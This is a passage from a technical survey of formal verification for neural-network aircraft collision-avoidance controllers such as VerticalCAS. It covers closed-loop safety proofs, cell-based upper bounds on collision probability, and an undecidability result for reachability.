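Julian and Kochenderfer report that both systems can be proved safe within suitable limits on the aircraft's motion. For VerticalCAS, they studied intruders in level flight. The VerticalCAS networks give the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time, so a controller can fall well short of matching every action in its table and still have a proof of closed-loop safety. When they relaxed the limits, they found possible collisions. In some cases they could restore the guarantee by adding penalties to certain advisories during flight, or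 by lowering the penalty for alerts so that the system warns earlier.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

A forward search treats a collision that needs a very unlikely series of movements like any other. Katz and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on its probability. They divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to find all the advisories the network can give in each cell. For an advisory a in a cell c, the bound is

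P(c, a) = Σ pᵢ × (the largest bound of any cell that outcome i can reach),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. The bound for the cell is the largest P(c, a) among the possible advisories. Cells that contain a collision have a bound of 1.

For example, suppose an aircraft responds normally with probability 0.9 and wrongly with probability 0.1. A normal response leads to cells with bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, and a wrong one to cells with bounds of 0.2 and 0.3. Using the larger bound for each response gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048. If the network could also give another advisory in this cell with a bound of 0.06, the cell's bound would be 0.06.

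Large cells make the bound useless. In a smaller version of the problem, where the intruder's vertical speed was fixed, 340,000 cells gave only the trivial bound of 1. The program then split the cells where the outcomes differed most, and with 12 million cells the bound fell to 0.0268.

For the full VerticalCAS problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It covers encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

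- If both aircraft start in level flight, the probability of a collision is below 4.73%.
- From any starting state, it is below 6.05%. The worst case has both aircraft descending quickly, with the intruder about 660 feet below.

These figures apply to the worst starting position in an encounter that is already dangerous, so they are not collision rates per flight. In the model, aircraft respond late and, after an alert, accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The figures are still far too high to prove the system safe. Katz and colleagues expect more computing time to lower them. An early run of the method also exposed an easily missed mistake in the limits used to generate the network policy.

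A rounding layer would remove one source of pessimism from the analysis. If the analysis uses the same cells as the rounding rule, the controller can give only one advisory in each cell, so the program never has to use the worst of several possible advisories. The next cell would still be uncertain.

### What no method can decide

No program can settle closed-loop safety for every network. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a system that only stores the network's last output and returns it as the next input. They build a network with three inputs and three outputs that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number memories. The first input holds the current line of the program and the other two hold the memories, so each run of the network executes one instruction. A method that could always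 determine whether the network reaches a given state could also determine whether any such program stops, which is known to be impossible.

The construction needs memories that can grow without limit. A finite model with a fixed set of cells avoids the problem because a computer can explore all of it, but such a model isn't always complete. For some classes of systems, a program can eventually find any collision by checking one step, then two, then three, and so on, but it may run forever if there is no collision.

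Bak plans to store irregular sets of states in decision diagrams whose tests are linear inequalities. This could help the backward search, which has to split a set into many pieces whenever the network gives different advisories in different parts of it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that lack exact state information. The 2025 finite-precision proofs by Teuber and colleagues also cover the whole control loop.

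*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) addresses an earlier step, finding a controller whose closed loop reaches its goal and avoids obstacles. Exact verification of such a loop can take too long, so many verifiers are sound but incomplete. Finding a suitable controller is still hard when there are many obstacles. A project that compresses a table can't change the policy freely, but where the table allows several actions, it could choose those that make the closed loop easier to verify.
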